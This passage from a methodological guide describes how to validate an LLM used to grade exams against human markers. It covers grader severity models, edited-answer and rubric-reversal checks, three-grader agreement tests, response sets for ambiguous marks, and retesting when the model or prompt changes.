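$$\log\frac{P^{(1)}_k}{P^{(1)}_{k-1}} - \log\frac{P^{(2)}_k}{P^{(2)}_{k-1}} = \alpha_2 - \alpha_1$$

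Here $P^{(j)}_k$ is the probability that grader $j$ gives level $k$, and $\alpha_j$ is that grader's severity. If one grader is equally likely to give a script either of two adjacent levels, a second grader who is one unit more severe has a 27 per cent chance of giving the higher level, rather than 50. The team can enter each version of the prompt as a separate grader and compare the severities.

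The model needs shared scripts to connect the graders. The computer-vision exam had ten fixed pairs of graders, and no script was marked by more than one pair, so the human marks alone cannot show whether a pair gave lower marks because it was harsher or because its students were weaker. Having every grader mark a few of the same scripts would solve this. The machine could also connect the pairs by marking every script, but only if it is equally severe with every pair's students. When every grader marks every script, as the three instructors did on the Linux exam, simple averages are usually enough.

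Using one severity value per grader also assumes that the grader is equally severe with weak and strong work. A machine that compresses the scale scores weak work too high and strong work too low, and its estimated severity may look normal because these errors cancel, so the results by band are still necessary.

### Checking that marks respond to the criteria

The team should also change the rubric and check that the marks change as expected, because a machine can agree closely with human markers without applying the rubric. First, the team needs to grade some unchanged scripts several times to measure random variation. For their repeat marking, Corsi and colleagues chose scripts from every degree class at each university, which also guards against a model that is stable only on typical work.

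The four-mark question about a ball falling ten metres gives two marks for method, one for the calculation and one for the unit. If the team deletes the unit criterion and reduces the total to three, answers without a unit should no longer lose that mark, and the other marks should stay the same. If the team reverses the criterion, so that an answer earns the mark only when the unit is missing, every answer should earn the mark under exactly one of the original and reversed versions. A criterion such as "gives a wrong unit" would not be an exact reversal. Small models have often failed reversal tests, as described earlier.

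The team should also edit the answers while keeping the rubric fixed, because an automated grader might follow a strange reversed rule yet still fail to apply the ordinary version. For example, the original answer might start with $v^2 = 2gh$, substitute to get 196, and conclude that the speed is 14 m/s.

| Change to the answer | Expected mark out of 4 |
|---|---|
| "14 metres per second" instead of "14 m/s" | 4 |
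| Another letter for the height | 4 |
| No substitution step between the equation and the answer | Whatever the team's convention gives |
| A final value of 16 m/s, with everything else the same | 3 |

The last row is needed because a machine that gave every answer a 4 would pass the first two. For the third row, the team must agree on a ruling before it sees the machine's mark. Human graders should also mark the edited answers, mixed in with other scripts, to check that the expected marks are right.

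These pairs test only the conventions the team thought of, and tidy edits are easier to grade than real scripts. Real answers that the machine and the humans graded differently are a good source of further pairs. For the dye question, the team could test "moves more" against "moves faster".

### Tests that use three graders

With two graders, it is hard to tell which of them is unusual. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for at least three human graders who mark the same work. It works as follows:

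1. Set aside one grader. On each script, compare how close that grader and the machine are to the remaining graders.
2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of scripts on which the machine is at least as close as the human, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the human is at least as close as the machine. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the machine's lower cost.
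4. Repeat this for each grader, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human graders are experts, 0.15 for trained students and 0.1 for casual online workers, so the machine can pass without being as good as the humans. Suppose that on 100 scripts the machine is closer on 30, the expert is closer on 40, and they tie on the other 30. Ties count for both, so $\rho^f$ is 0.60 and $\rho^h$ is 0.70, and the difference of 0.1 is within the allowance of 0.2. This result is not statistically significant with 100 scripts, but it would be with 300 in the same proportions, at least before the correction. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with 0.1.

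The test counts how often the machine is closer but doesn't measure by how much. A machine that is slightly closer on most scripts but 20 marks out on a few could pass, although the paired test would probably show the problem. The test can also mislead when nearly all the work deserves the same mark. In one set of machine-written summaries, human experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on that criterion because it gave top scores about as often, although its ratings across all criteria barely correlated with the human ones (0.12). Calderon and colleagues conclude from this case that each criterion needs its own test.

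A small course may have only one experienced examiner. In that case, one suggestion is to test whether the automated grader agrees with the examiner more closely than less experienced graders, such as teaching assistants, do. The automated grader will look good by comparison if those graders are weak, so the team should also report how closely those graders agree with the examiner.

In a large course, different people usually mark different scripts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this case, though each script still needs at least three human marks. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of scripts and three human marks for each, replaces one of the three with the machine's mark, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the machine passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10 per cent. About 100 items were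 often enough.

This allowance grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, random marks began to pass once human agreement was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. A machine that follows the majority can also pass while consistently contradicting a minority of graders, a problem that arose with the missing citations in the Thai bar exam. Like the paired test, these two tests cannot detect a bias that the machine shares with all the graders.

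### When a rubric allows more than one mark

All of these tests treat a human mark as the only mark the grader thought was right. But sometimes a grader considers both a 1 and a 2 defensible and has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that recording a single choice permanently loses information.

Suppose ten human graders mark an answer, and five give it a 1 and five a 2. Half of them may think only a 1 is right and the other half only a 2, or all ten may accept either mark and have chosen one at random. The marks are the same in both cases, but in the first the team has a disagreement to settle, while in the second either mark from an automated grader is acceptable.

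Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking each human rater for a response set, which is every mark the rater considers reasonable. The team can then calculate the share of raters who would accept each possible mark. If the automated grader also returns response sets over several runs, the team can compare its shares with the raters' shares using their mean squared difference. If it returns a single mark, the team can use a simpler measure, coverage, which is the share of scripts on which enough raters, say half, would accept that mark.

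In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the model that agreed best with single ratings sometimes performed up to 30 per cent worse than the model chosen with response sets. The tasks included relevance, factuality and toxicity, so this figure may not apply to exams. The toxicity data contained only single ratings, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it. In one analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge when the assumed share was 20 per cent or less, and Mistral Small was the best when it was 30 per cent or more. A team that collects response sets directly does not have to make this assumption.

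In the four-script example, the team could ask both graders for their response sets. If both would accept anything from 4 to 8 on script 3, the rubric does not determine a single score for it. If one would accept only a 4 and the other only an 8, they are applying different rules. If both would accept only a 5 on script 2, the machine's 7 is an error by their shared standard.

Response sets, in which graders list every mark they would accept, work only when there are few possible marks. On a 100-point scale, graders would have to list degree classes or bands instead. Cautious graders may also list so many marks that almost any machine would pass. Coverage, the share of the machine's marks that fall within these sets, does not reveal whether a machine always picks the highest acceptable mark, which is another reason to measure and report its bias. Students still need a single mark, so the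 team has to decide whether to give them the highest acceptable one.

Clarifying the rubric first may save marking time. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, when the task told raters what to do in unclear cases, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a model as three ratings per item were without those instructions.

### Separating a prompt fault from an ambiguous rubric

When the automated grader and the human graders disagree, the team can compare the marks given by its own teachers, the automated grader, and competent outside graders who see only the grading prompt.

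| Own teachers | Outside graders | Machine | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Differ from the teachers | Matches the outsiders | The prompt lacks a rule that the teachers share |
| Agree | Match the teachers | Differs | The model misread the work or misapplied the prompt |
| Disagree | Also disagree | Either | The rubric is ambiguous |

The outside graders need to mark only the disputed scripts and a few undisputed ones. Their marks are not conclusive, because they may follow conventions from their own courses. A stronger test is to write a rule for the disputed point, give it to both the teachers and the machine, and have them mark new scripts of the same kind. If the teachers' marks move closer together as well as the machine's marks changing, the rubric was ambiguous. If the teachers already agreed and only the machine's marks change, the problem was probably in the prompt.

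Errors across the whole sample can also help show whether the rubric is ambiguous. At KAUST, the fine-tuned models made larger errors on scripts where the two humans disagreed more (correlations of 0.35 to 0.48), which Habibullah and colleagues interpret as a sign that the rubric was ambiguous for those scripts. Some correlation would appear even with a clear rubric, because the average of two marks is a less reliable standard when the marks are far apart. The same models showed no consistent pattern before training, so ambiguity in the rubric is unlikely to explain most of their original errors.

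### Repeating the test

A test result applies only to the prompt, model and exam tested. Across the 17 open-weight models that marked both KAUST exams with the neutral prompt, accuracy on one exam had almost no correlation with accuracy on the other (−0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was the least accurate on the first exam and tied for the most accurate on the second.

The team should record the exact model version, settings and prompt, and repeat the test when any of them changes. At first, the team can test a new model version on the same held-out scripts and edited answers without new human marks. But once the team revises the prompt in response to those results, the scripts become part of the calibration set. Double-marking a few dozen new scripts each term would provide a fresh held-out set and show whether the human graders' own standard has shifted.
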